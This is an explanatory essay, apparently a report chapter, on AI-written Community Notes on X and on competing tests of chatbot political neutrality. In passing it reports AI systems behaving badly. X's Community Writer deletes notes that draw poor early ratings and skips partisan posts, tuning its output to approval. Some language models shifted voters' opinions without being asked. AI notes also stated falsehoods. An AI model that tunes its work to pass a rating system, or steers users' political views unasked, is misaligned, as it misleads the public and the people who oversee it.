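X's own staff helped make the case for letting AI write Community Notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De et al., June 2025) proposed that both people and language models write notes, but that only people decide which ones to show. It argued that this would speed up corrections without losing trust or legitimacy, because a diverse community of raters would still be in charge. X opened the programme to AI note writers in July and admitted the first on September 2.

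Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the rules from the inside, since they run Community Notes. A new AI account first writes practice notes that raters don't see. Of its latest 50, at least 95% must have working links and at least 98% must be free of abuse. Another model also checks whether the notes address the claim without adding opinion. After that, the number of notes the account can submit depends on its record:

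hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) ÷ all notes submitted

An AI account with a hit rate of 10% can write 50 notes a day, and one with a hit rate of 20% can write the maximum of 500. Raters see purple text identifying each note as AI-written. Of 65 accounts that started the process, 32 had published a note by June 2026 and 19 were still active.

In *World's First AI Community Note*, Nathan Young, an early operator, thanks the investor Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Foundation for funding the work. X doesn't require operators to disclose their funders, whereas the fact-checkers' code requires independent outlets to disclose their main ones.

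In February 2026, X added Collaborative Notes. When a user requests a note, Grok writes a first draft, and contributors then improve it through ratings and suggestions (Engadget, *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*, 2026).

### How raters have treated AI notes

The broadest comparison is *AI Writers on Community Notes* by R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington. It uses X's public data from September 2025 to March 2026, when 24 AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes.

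| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Reached a verdict, helpful or not helpful | 6,391 | 51,248 |
| Rated helpful and shown | 5,673 | 35,118 |
| Helpful share of all notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Helpful share of notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |

The AI advantage also held in politics, where raters approved 15.8% of AI notes and 5.7% of human ones. This supports the idea that AI can write corrections both parties will accept. But it doesn't show that an AI would do better than a person on the same post, because the two mostly write about different posts. During much of this period, X offered AI writers only posts that enough users had already flagged, while people could write about anything. AI accounts also lose part of their quota when their notes fail, which gives their operators a reason to skip doubtful cases.

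About 17.6% of the human notes argued that a post was *not* misleading. AI accounts can't submit notes of this kind, and X doesn't display them. Leaving them out would raise the human success rate only to about 10.9%, so they explain little of the gap.

A more serious problem is that the 88.8% figure excludes the four-fifths of AI notes that never reached a verdict, some of which had many ratings. X has a filter that stops a note when its early support comes mainly from one side, and R Street treated such notes as having no verdict. The figure therefore leaves out many of the notes that divided the parties, which matter most for legitimacy.

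Li and Bakker avoided part of this problem by comparing AI and human notes on the same posts. They ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok to search for evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write it. They instructed it to use sources from across the political spectrum. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

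In the raw figures, X showed a smaller share of the AI's notes (13.07%) than of the human notes (18.02%), the reverse of R Street's result. But the AI's notes tended to arrive late, because the AI had to wait for users to flag a post. They averaged 60 ratings, compared with 110 for the human notes, and the formula penalises notes with few ratings.

Individual ratings tell a different story. Raters in the political centre scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher on the scale from 0 to 1. For other raters, the advantage depended on their viewpoint, v:

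AI advantage ≈ 0.104 − 0.087v − 0.190v²

This comes to about 0.10 for someone fairly far to the left (v = −0.5) but only 0.01 for someone equally far to the right (v = +0.5). Beyond about +0.55, the curve suggests that raters liked AI notes less than human ones, although a curve like this is least reliable at its ends. AI notes did better on average with left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters, as Li and Bakker emphasise, but the gain was smallest on the right, where distrust of fact-checkers is most common.

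The choice of sources may be one reason. The AI cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes and Snopes in 3.9%, compared with 1.6% and 0.7% for human writers, who more often linked to other posts on X (18.7% of notes). Someone who thinks journalists are biased may well find a link to a post more convincing, but Li and Bakker didn't test this.

The AI notes' overall advantage was also modest. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating 71.0% of the time. They rated the AI note higher in 15.8% of cases and the human note higher in 13.2%. Li and Bakker then recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged 0.21 for helpfulness and human notes 0.18, but the difference in how many notes would have appeared could be due to chance.

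Raters could see that an AI had written these notes, so the label evidently doesn't put most of them off. But the field test didn't vary the label separately from the text, as a source-label experiment would. A dislike of AI could have reduced support for the notes while better writing increased it.

Raters can also tick reasons for their scores. They credited AI notes with good sources more often than human-written notes (58% against 51%) and marked them as argumentative or biased less often (15% against 22%). But they also said more often that the AI notes weren't needed (37% against 26%). R Street found the same weakness. For example, one AI note correctly identified where a meme character came from, but the post was only making a joke. This fits the negative machine heuristic, a stereotype that is partly right here.

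### Who writes the notes people see

In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible Community Notes, according to Indicator. R Street's figure of 7.4% is lower partly because it is a share of all notes written, most of which never appear. Raters approved AI notes about twice as often as human ones, so AI accounts in R Street's data wrote 13.9% of the notes that X showed. Most of the remaining difference is due to growth in AI note-writing. AI accounts wrote 93 notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026, and R Street's data ended in March.

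| Period | Accounts counted | Share of notes written | Share of notes shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 24 AI accounts | 7.4% | 13.9% |
| Early May 2026 | Eight AI accounts | Not reported | 50.3% |
| June 2026 | X's own AI writer | 41% | 52% |
| September 2026 | Six accounts running X's AI writer | Not reported | 55% |

The last two rows change how to interpret the others, because they show that even people who studied the programme closely had not known who was writing most of the AI notes. In May, Indicator described the people behind the bots as "hobbyists and researchers", and R Street thought the most productive AI writers belonged to small operators, often individuals. Then Miller and colleagues reported on the Community Writer, an AI note writer that X itself runs through several accounts. DiResta (2026) worked out in *Briefing*, a newsletter item for Indicator,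 that X's six accounts had written more than 90% of AI notes in September.

The Community Writer first predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note. Two versions of Grok then research and draft notes, one of them trained on what raters have approved before. Other models reject drafts that they predict will fail. After submitting a note, the system checks its ratings every minute and deletes it if it looks unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. In June 2026, the system produced about 240,000 drafts, of which about 3,600 became visible notes.

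Miller and colleagues say that the Community Writer uses only the public interface and faces the same quotas as everyone else. That is compatible with DiResta's point that outsiders have to pay for Grok and for data from X, while X's engineers can use both for free. She also found that about 9% of the notes from X's accounts earned a helpful rating once deleted notes were counted, which is about the same as other leading bots and worse than some of the most prolific humans. X's dominance therefore seems to come more from volume and speed than from better notes.

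### Accurate notes that never appeared

After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on June 2, 2026, a rumour spread on X that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The Associated Press's automated feed had added some candidates' votes one minute before it added his, and somebody took a screenshot in between. Pratt received 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either of his main rivals. A federal prosecutor from the Trump administration reviewed the official records and called the claim false.

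In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) examined 60 notes that contributors had proposed on 29 posts about the rumour. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Of the 60 notes, 51 corrected the claim, including 13 that AI accounts had written without human help. None of them appeared. Most had enough ratings, but the raters were deadlocked.

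As in the worked example, either side can veto a note. If nearly everyone on one side rejects it, the note fails however much the other side supports it, and better evidence helps only if it changes raters' minds. DiResta thinks the rule works well for scams, miracle cures and AI-generated images, which no party has a stake in defending. She has since built an AI note writer for the midterm elections. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), she concludes that requiring consensus makes notes seem more legitimate but often leaves intensely partisan claims uncorrected.

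NewsGuard found much the same on a larger scale. In October 2026 it reported that 93.1% of the false midterm claims it examined on X had no visible note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Deadlock is only part of the reason, because AI can also write far more notes than volunteers have time to rate. DiResta reports that 88% of all notes are in the "Needs More Ratings" category, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes in that category in June had fewer than ten ratings.

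X's own AI writer could worsen the lack of notes on partisan claims. To save raters' time, it skips posts that seem unlikely to get an approved note and deletes notes that get poor early ratings. Even an accurate note on a bitterly partisan claim may seem unlikely to be approved, so the AI may not attempt one. R Street's figures suggest the opposite, since AI notes on politics succeeded almost three times as often as human ones, but they don't include posts on which no AI attempted a note.

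### Mistakes and organised voting

The raters do catch errors. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an analysis by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. Raters kept one AI note about an incident in September 2025 from appearing after it stated that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, and they blocked another that called him a private citizen.

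A third mistake spread even though human raters never approved it. In October 2025 an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note wrongly stating that a new MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. Only contributors could see the draft, but screenshots of it circulated, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on them in a post that he later deleted. An unapproved note has no official standing, but people who see a screenshot of one can mistake it for an approved note. The bot eventually corrected itself.

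The AI can also check the wrong thing. Under one of the most viral posts about the Pratt rumour, X's Collaborative Notes tool confirmed that the screenshot matched what news sites had briefly displayed, but didn't address whether Pratt had really received no votes. Raters had not approved this mistaken version of the note, which the tool later updated.

Raters are open to pressure. In 2025 the Tow Center found that a conspiracy channel on Telegram had asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note that corrected one of its claims. CJR reported that the note had earned a helpful rating within about three hours and lost it about a day later, though the timing doesn't prove that the campaign caused the loss. The Tow Center found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and another. Blocking a good note is easier than getting a bad one shown, because a note needs approval from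 both sides and a group can block it by turning only one of them against it.

### Whether legitimacy can come from the raters

Miller and colleagues call human contributors the "core and ultimate authority" of Community Notes. This is a strong defence by Tyler's standards of procedural justice, because contributors from any party have a voice and X applies one published formula to all of them. Meta's programme never let the public vote on a fact-checker's rating. Agreement across parties is only one possible definition of neutrality, but people on both sides can understand it.

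It is less certain that readers care about the vote. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) found that people trusted Community Notes more than simple flags that only call a post misleading. Miller and colleagues, summarizing that experiment, attribute the extra trust to notes being tailored to the post they correct. If so, an AI can earn the same trust with a good explanation, but a professional fact-checker probably could too, without any raters. The result also concerns trust rather than legitimacy.

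How people respond to notes on their own posts would be better evidence of legitimacy. Miller and colleagues cite research in which a visible note roughly doubled the odds that the author deleted the post. Some presumably deleted their posts because they accepted the correction, while others may have wanted to end an embarrassment.

Concentrated authorship weakens the argument but does not defeat it. Raters can reject a note, but they can't approve one that nobody has written, so whoever writes most of the notes has a lot of influence over which claims get checked and on what evidence. Critics of fact-checkers also complained about which claims were chosen. The complaint is more awkward for X because Musk spread the Pratt rumour and his company runs the most productive note writer. There is no evidence that the Community Writer protects him, and AI accounts did try to correct that rumour.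 But X's critics have the same grounds for suspicion that Republicans had about fact-checkers, and X could reduce that suspicion by showing beside each visible note who operates the account that wrote it.

People still write competing notes. In June 2026, 30% of posts with a visible note had received no AI proposal. On another 42%, only AI accounts had proposed notes. Miller and colleagues take the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. That may be right, but it is also possible that nobody else had noticed the post, or that volunteers have stopped trying to compete with AI accounts that propose notes first.

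Organised voting is a more direct threat, because the argument depends on raters judging each note independently. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* based its conclusion on simulated ratings run through X's open-source formula. X's extra safeguards may stop some of the attacks that work on the basic version, but they can't do much about a large group of real people who sincerely want a correction to disappear.

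The lack of notes on partisan claims is the biggest problem for the argument. Under the bridging rule, people mostly don't have to accept decisions they have lost, because a note appears only after many raters on the side it hurts have approved it. The system withholds the verdicts that side would reject. That is a reasonable way to choose corrections people will accept, and probably a good use of AI. But widespread acceptance of the published notes doesn't show that partisans would accept an AI's judgment on the claims they care about most.

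To address the shortage of ratings, R Street suggests adding AI raters, trained on human ratings from across the political spectrum, whose scores would count for less than a person's. More notes would get a verdict, but it would be harder to say that people had decided which notes to accept, particularly if X ran both the AI raters and the most productive note writer.

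## Tests of political neutrality and why they disagree

A neutrality standard is a rule for deciding whether an arbiter is politically fair. X's bridging rule in effect applies one such standard, treating a note as neutral when people on both sides approve of it. Researchers who test chatbots use several others, and their results conflict. In tests since January 2025, Grok has ranked both as one of the least left-leaning chatbots and as the most left-leaning.

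Almost all of these tests ask chatbots about policy, such as whether to keep the death penalty, rather than whether a particular claim is true. They are only an indirect guide to AI arbiters, because a chatbot could favour higher taxes and still check claims about taxes fairly.

### Asking the public which answers look slanted

In the largest test, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 language models questions on 30 political topics, then had ordinary Americans compare the answers without telling them which model wrote each one. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views.

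Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. The slant they saw in OpenAI's models was four times as large as in Google's, which came closest to neutral. Models from Musk's xAI had the second-largest perceived slant to the left. Hall writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that the researchers later repeated the test on the major models available by late summer 2025, and that xAI's Grok then had the largest.

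One answer that people saw as left-leaning came from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The answer was that the death penalty should be abolished because it gives nobody a second chance, with no mention of victims' families or deterrence.

Hiding the models' names greatly changes how people judge their politics. Americans split along party lines over Grok's fact-checks when Renault and colleagues named it, but people in both parties rated unlabelled answers from xAI, Grok's developer, as left-leaning. A chatbot's political reputation can evidently be the opposite of the slant people see in its answers.

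The researchers also told the models to take a neutral stance. The answers then used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often, and people found them less slanted, better and more trustworthy. Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. This fix is easy, but it works partly by making a model less committal, which suits a question about the death penalty much better than one about whether a senator got a figure wrong.

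One objection is that readers may mistake plain facts for left-wing opinion. Hall replies that the questions were about values and had no correct answer, and that even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five major models in the later run. That is a good defence of the study, but a study of questions without correct answers can't predict how people would see a fact-check. Hall accepts that people may see even a plain statement of facts as biased, and his group plans to test questions with clear factual answers.

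### Counting one-sided answers

In June 2026 The Washington Post put 30 political questions to six chatbots and recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results:

| Chatbot | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
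| Arya, from the right-wing platform Gab | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Grok gave more purely right-leaning answers than any other chatbot, but even more of its answers were purely left-leaning. Gemini presented both sides 93% of the time. The test had only 30 questions, and Claude and Grok differed by a single answer, but the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is far too large to be due to chance.

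The percentages depend heavily on how the Post asked. It told the chatbots to answer in 30 words or fewer, which leaves little room for a second side. An independent rerun with AI graders got similar figures under the Post's instructions. But GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers fell to 62% without the word limit and to 34% without any of the style instructions. It fell to 16% when the rerun also dropped questions where few people in one party held the view the Post had assigned to their side.

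When the graders in the rerun judged where each answer ended up, and not just whether it mentioned both sides, they still placed 67% of GPT-5.5's remaining answers at least somewhat left of centre, most of them only moderately. The Post's method therefore seems to have exaggerated how one-sided the chatbots were but to have been right about the direction of their lean.

The Decoder raises a more basic problem with sorting answers into left and right. On some of the Post's topics, the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so a chatbot that stated the facts would count as biased. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, saying conquest could strengthen the economy. The Post's scoring counted this as more balanced, though many people in both parties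 would just think it a bad answer.

The scoring can also err the other way, because a chatbot could set out both sides every time, always conclude that the left was right, and still get a perfect score for balance. The Post published its code and analysis, so critics can at least see which answers produced the result and recount them by another rule.

### The companies' own tests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests whether a model gives equally good help to opposing political sides, rather than asking for the model's own opinions. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt might ask for a case for the Democrats' approach to healthcare, and its partner for a case for the Republicans' approach. A model fails a pair if it writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. An AI grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the answers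 and separately recorded how often a model mentioned opposing views and how often it refused to help.

In Anthropic's November 2025 test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, two Claude models scored 95% and 94%, GPT-5 scored 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic considers the differences among the top four too small to matter. It instructed Claude to be even-handed but gave GPT-5 and Gemini no such instructions, and it acknowledges that differences in setup may affect the comparison. The lack of instructions may have lowered GPT-5's score, though Gemini came first without them.

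Scores have risen since. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported a score of 98.3% without special instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Most of the gain came from the model treating the two sides more equally when users asked for funny political stories or help persuading someone. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%.

In October, Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for its three Claude 5.5 models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a website run by AI, also ran its own test with 36 mirrored pairs of prompts. A judge model from another company rated two of the Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. This result is reassuring but imprecise, because even a perfect score on 36 pairs is compatible with a true rate of about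 92%.

OpenAI's test looks for bias in the way ChatGPT talks to people. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) covers 100 topics, with five questions on each that run from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. The grader, a version of GPT-5, penalised five things:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
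- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side and neglecting another
- refusing a political question without good reason

On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more biased, OpenAI's older models scored as high as 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o). The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The models rarely showed bias on calmly worded questions. They showed moderate bias on charged questions, and the most on charged liberal ones.

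OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's replies show any political bias. That sounds tiny, but most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics. If one reply in 1,000 were political, biased replies could make up as much as

0.01% ÷ 0.1% = 10%

of the political ones. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and without the real one the estimate says little about people who ask about politics. OpenAI also left out answers that rely on web search, which chatbots need for checking recent claims and which bring in the bias of whatever sources they find.

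The conservative group MRC Free Speech America (2025) disputes OpenAI's finding that bias arises mainly from charged questions. It says it also got biased answers from neutral questions, including one that asked for a one-word answer on whether Republicans or Democrats were more responsible for that year's government shutdown. But a one-word limit has the same fault as the Post's 30-word limit, to a greater degree. It pushes a model to pick a side on a question that many people would answer with "both".

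Hall objects that the companies are grading themselves. A model with a political slant may not detect the same slant in another model's answer, and he says AI graders' ratings often differ from the public's views about which answers are slanted. Anthropic responds that it has published its test for anyone to run and has tried other graders. Claude's and GPT-5's grades matched on 92% of the pairs, while human graders agreed with one another on 85% in a similar exercise.

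This shows that the AI graders are consistent, which Hall hadn't denied, but not that they detect slant where the public sees it. The graders also differ in what they count as fair. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex, while Claude failed such pairs for not engaging with the request.

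### How one chatbot can come out at both ends

The contradictory results for Grok are easier to understand side by side with what each test measured.

| Test | What it measured | Grok | Google's Gemini | OpenAI's GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado, January 2025 | Four measures of political lean combined | Second least biased of 20 models | The two most biased | GPT-4o fourth most biased |
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, published May 2025 | Slant seen by readers who didn't know the source | Second most left-leaning company | Least slanted | Most left-leaning |
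| Anthropic, November 2025 | Equally good help for both sides | 96% | 97% | 89% |
| Khetan and Khetan, 2026 | Values shown in role-play, from −100 (right) to +100 (left) | −8 | +28 | +29 |
| The Washington Post, June 2026 | Answers with only left-leaning arguments | 40% | 7% | 80% |

The first row comes from Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. Rozado compared the models' wording with speeches by Democrats and Republicans in Congress, classified their policy recommendations, measured how warmly they wrote about 290 public figures, and gave them three political quizzes. He then averaged the four results. Every chatbot in ordinary use leaned left to some degree.

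Each of those measures can go wrong in a different way. Democrats in Congress say "affordable care" and "gun violence" more often than Republicans, who more often say "balanced budget" and "southern border". Rozado points out that the Democratic phrases may simply be more common in everyday English, in which case a model could sound Democratic just by using ordinary language. He also says a different mix of methods might produce a different ranking.

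The tests disagree partly because they were run at different times, on different versions of the models. Rozado tested Gemini 1.5 and an early Grok, while the Post tested Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.3. When Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots, only Grok had changed much as Washington's politics changed. Such quizzes are unreliable, though. Faulborn et al. (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, found that the popular Political Compass Test exaggerated the bias of some models and that measures of political bias often changed with the wording of the prompt. Still, the models they tested generally leaned further left after training to follow instructions than before it.

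The choice of a midpoint may matter even more. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 role-plays, such as a workplace union dispute, in which the pressure to take sides kept growing. Three AI judges scored the values in the replies. On a scale where positive scores lean left, seven models were clearly left of zero, at about +25 to +39. Grok scored about −8, but its answers varied so much that this could have been chance.

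But Khetan and Khetan had also shown the judges a deliberately balanced reply, and the judges gave it +15.5 on average. If +15.5 is the real centre, Claude is only about nine points to the left of it:

24.8 − 15.5 = 9.3

Grok is then about 23 points to the right, narrowly the furthest of the models from the centre, although it was the closest to zero on the original scale. One balanced reply is far too little to recalibrate a whole test, but it does show that a ranking of eight models can change greatly even when their answers stay the same.

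Studies using different methods have fairly well established that most popular chatbots lean somewhat to the left of the American centre on policy, and people across the political spectrum can see it. How far they lean and which leans most are much less certain. A single score doesn't prove neutrality or bias, because it mostly reflects the choice of method.

### Rival standards and what each one costs

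None of these tests says what a fair set of verdicts would look like. At least five neutrality standards are in use or on offer:

- **Accuracy:** the arbiter is fair if its verdicts are right.
- **Equal error rates:** it makes mistakes equally often for both parties.
- **Equal verdict rates:** it flags the same share of each party's posts.
- **Balanced argument:** it gives each side's case comparable space and care.
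- **Maximum equal approval:** as many people as possible on each side, in equal shares, think it represents them fairly.

The standards can't all hold at once. Suppose an arbiter checks 1,000 posts from each of two parties, and 200 of Party A's posts and 100 of Party B's are false. A perfect arbiter flags exactly the false posts. It meets the first two standards but fails the third, because A's supporters see twice as many flags on their side.

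To even things up, the arbiter could flag the same number of posts, N, from each party. If N lies between 100 and 200, it has to leave 200 − N of A's false posts alone and flag N − 100 of B's true ones, so the number of mistakes is at least

(200 − N) + (N − 100) = 100

If N is 100, the arbiter leaves 100 false posts unflagged. If N is 200, it flags 100 true ones, and at 150 it makes 50 mistakes of each kind. The total never falls below 100, so when the parties differ in how often they post falsehoods, an arbiter that flags the same number of posts from each must get some wrong.

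Accuracy alone is not enough either. An arbiter that let through all 100 of B's false posts and judged everything else correctly would be right about 1,900 of 2,000 posts, or 95%, but all of its mistakes would favour B.

Equal error rates would rule that arbiter out, which is why they are attractive. They still leave both parties with something to complain about. Suppose that a more realistic arbiter catches 90% of false posts and wrongly flags 5% of true ones, whichever party they come from:

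| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| False posts flagged | 180 | 90 |
| True posts flagged by mistake | 40 | 45 |
| Total flagged | 220 | 135 |
| Share of flags that are mistaken | 18% | 33% |

Party A can complain that the arbiter flags it far more often. Party B can complain that a third of the flags on its posts are wrong, against less than a fifth for A. Both complaints are true, although the arbiter follows the same rule for everyone. Flags on B's posts are less reliable because B has fewer false posts and more true ones that the arbiter can flag by mistake. As long as the arbiter flags some true posts and the parties' rates of falsehood differ, equal error rates will always produce this difference in reliability.

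Balanced argument avoids counting verdicts and suits disagreements about values, but on a factual question it can misstate the evidence. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and Gemini answered that it was up to each person to decide. Google quickly fixed that answer. Hall uses the example to argue that neutrality is right when the evidence is mixed or the question depends on values, but that a model should say so plainly when the evidence is overwhelming. He admits that it is enormously difficult to decide which kind of question a model is facing.

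Most of the companies agree with him in principle. Anthropic asks Claude to stay factually accurate on every topic and to offer several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. OpenAI counts uneven coverage as bias only where several legitimate viewpoints exist. It is therefore unfair to accuse them of wanting false balance. But partisans disagree about what counts as a consensus or a legitimate viewpoint, and in practice the company decides.

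### Stray's proposal

The last standard on the list is meant to take that decision away from the company. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025), a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in Berkeley, proposes a standard he calls maximum equal approval. Under this standard, a chatbot asked about a controversial topic should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would call a fair account of their view, with the same percentage approving on both sides.

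A company could measure it with a survey. Suppose 90% of liberals and 40% of conservatives approve of one answer, 65% of each approve of a second, and 50% of each approve of a third. The second answer scores best. The first has the same average approval, but liberals approve of it far more than conservatives do. The third is equally balanced, but fewer people approve of it. This test resembles the bridging rule, except that Stray asks people whether their view is represented fairly, while Community Notes raters say whether a note is helpful.

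Stray thinks accuracy is not enough, because it is easy to mislead people using only true facts. He also rejects the idea that a neutral AI should leave people's opinions unchanged. In an experiment from early 2024, conversations with several language models moved voters towards Joe Biden by up to two percentage points, though nobody had told the models to persuade anyone. Stray doesn't think this proves bias, because the voters may have heard better arguments. Training a model to have no effect on opinions would make it hide good arguments, or even lie, to stop people changing their minds.

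His standard fits legitimacy better than the others because it depends on the judgment of people on the losing side, and they could plausibly agree that an answer meets it. A person who believes a false rumour about vote counting might grant that an answer describes their view fairly if it explains why people believe the rumour, even though it rejects it.

If many believers approve only of answers that leave the matter open, the rule would favour leaving it open, however strong the evidence. This is more or less what happened to the notes about Spencer Pratt's votes. Stray concedes that the process won't always give an ideal result, and he recommends it as a default when nobody has more specific knowledge. In Pratt's case, a published vote count provided that knowledge. For an AI arbiter, maximum equal approval seems more useful for deciding how to word a verdict than for deciding what the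 verdict should be.

### Whether one party's posts really are false more often

The worked example assumed that one party posts falsehoods more often than the other. If both post them equally often, then verdict asymmetry, in which judges find one party's posts false more often than the other's, would be good evidence of bias. Checking the posts could show whether the parties differ, but critics don't trust the checkers. Two studies tried to avoid this problem by having other people judge.

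*Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) followed 9,000 politically active Twitter users from the 2020 American election, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one. Those who had shared the pro-Trump hashtag were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended later as those who had shared the pro-Biden one.

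The same users had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, which could explain what looks like discrimination. This difference in sharing remained whether the researchers defined quality using ratings by experts, by panels of ordinary people with equal numbers from each party, or by Republicans alone. Mosleh and colleagues found the same pattern in seven other datasets from Twitter, Facebook and surveys, which ran from 2016 to 2023 and included people in 16 countries.

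The Republican panels' ratings are the study's most persuasive evidence, because liberal journalists can't have caused a gap that appears when Republicans do the rating. The study shows that a neutral rule against sharing low-quality news would have suspended more Trump supporters. The unequal suspensions are therefore not evidence of bias by themselves, though the study does not prove that Twitter was fair.

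Its weakness is that it rated websites rather than individual claims, and a site's quality doesn't determine whether a given story is true. Ordinary people also tend to distrust sites they have never heard of, which could count against small conservative outlets whatever they publish.

In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation on X's Community Notes*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) found that X's users had flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. Because of the bridging rule, left-leaning raters could not have imposed these verdicts alone. Renault and colleagues later found that the verdicts of Grok and Perplexity also went against Republicans more often.

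The bridging rule guards against partisan bias in the verdict on each post, but not in which posts volunteers choose to examine. If volunteers examined 2,300 Republican posts and 1,000 Democratic ones and found the same share misleading in each group, they would flag 2.3 times as many Republican posts. Renault and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the numbers of Republicans and Democrats on X. But Republicans might still post more about politics or reach more people on a platform whose owner shares their views, and widely seen posts attract more notes.

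Greene and colleagues' suggestion for PolitiFact would help here too. If researchers drew posts at random from each party and gave them to mixed panels with the names removed, nobody could attribute the difference to the choice of posts. Until someone runs such a test on a large scale, the 2.3 figure is good evidence of the direction of the difference but poor evidence of its size.

The two studies offset each other's weaknesses fairly well. Mosleh and colleagues measured everything their users shared from rated sites, so their result doesn't depend on anyone choosing which posts to check. Renault and colleagues judged posts instead of websites. Different flaws are unlikely to have biased both results in the same direction. An accurate AI arbiter would therefore probably rule against Republicans more often than Democrats in the United States at present, and many Republicans would take that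 as proof of its bias.

The data come from a period dominated by Trump, the pandemic and disputed elections, and the gap in falsehoods between the parties could narrow or reverse. An average difference between the parties also doesn't justify judging a particular Republican's post more harshly than the evidence warrants.

### Which disputes better measurement could settle

Much of the argument is about facts that researchers could collect. They could test whether an arbiter treats the parties alike by giving it the same claim twice, once from a Democrat and once from a Republican, and comparing the verdicts. Anthropic's paired prompts come close to this for requests for help, but none of the tests described here does it for verdicts. Researchers could also measure error rates separately for each party on randomly chosen posts, run every test with and without a word limit, and compare AI graders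 with panels of voters. If Grok and Gemini still swapped places in the rankings from one test to another, it would be because the tests measure different qualities.

Such work would not settle how to weigh a false post left up against a true post flagged. In the worked example, someone who cares most about free speech would rather leave 100 false posts alone, while someone who cares most about stopping a deadly rumour would rather flag 100 true ones. They could agree on every figure and still disagree about which arbiter was fair. Nor would such work settle whether an arbiter should check posts at random, which treats authors equally, or check the most widely seen posts, which prevents more harm.

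People also disagree about how far an arbiter should defer to prevailing opinion. Hall acknowledges that an AI with a cautious, neutral tone may reinforce the status quo, which is itself a slant. He sees no fully satisfying solution and advises companies to decide which values they won't compromise on. He also worries that users who picked a chatbot that matched their politics would hear only what they already believe.

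Even the midpoint between the parties is partly a matter of choice, because the parties' positions change. Not long ago, most Republican politicians proudly cited the economic evidence against tariffs. A chatbot that kept giving the same answer about tariffs would now score further left on any test whose endpoints are the parties' current positions. Its maker could keep a perfect score only by changing the answer whenever a party changed its position.

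## Who claims the right to define neutrality

If the midpoint between the parties is partly a matter of choice, whoever chooses it has power over every arbiter that must meet it. Since 2025 the United States government has claimed some of that power. The dispute over arbiters is now largely about the companies that build them and the officials who want to regulate those companies.

### Rules for the models the government buys

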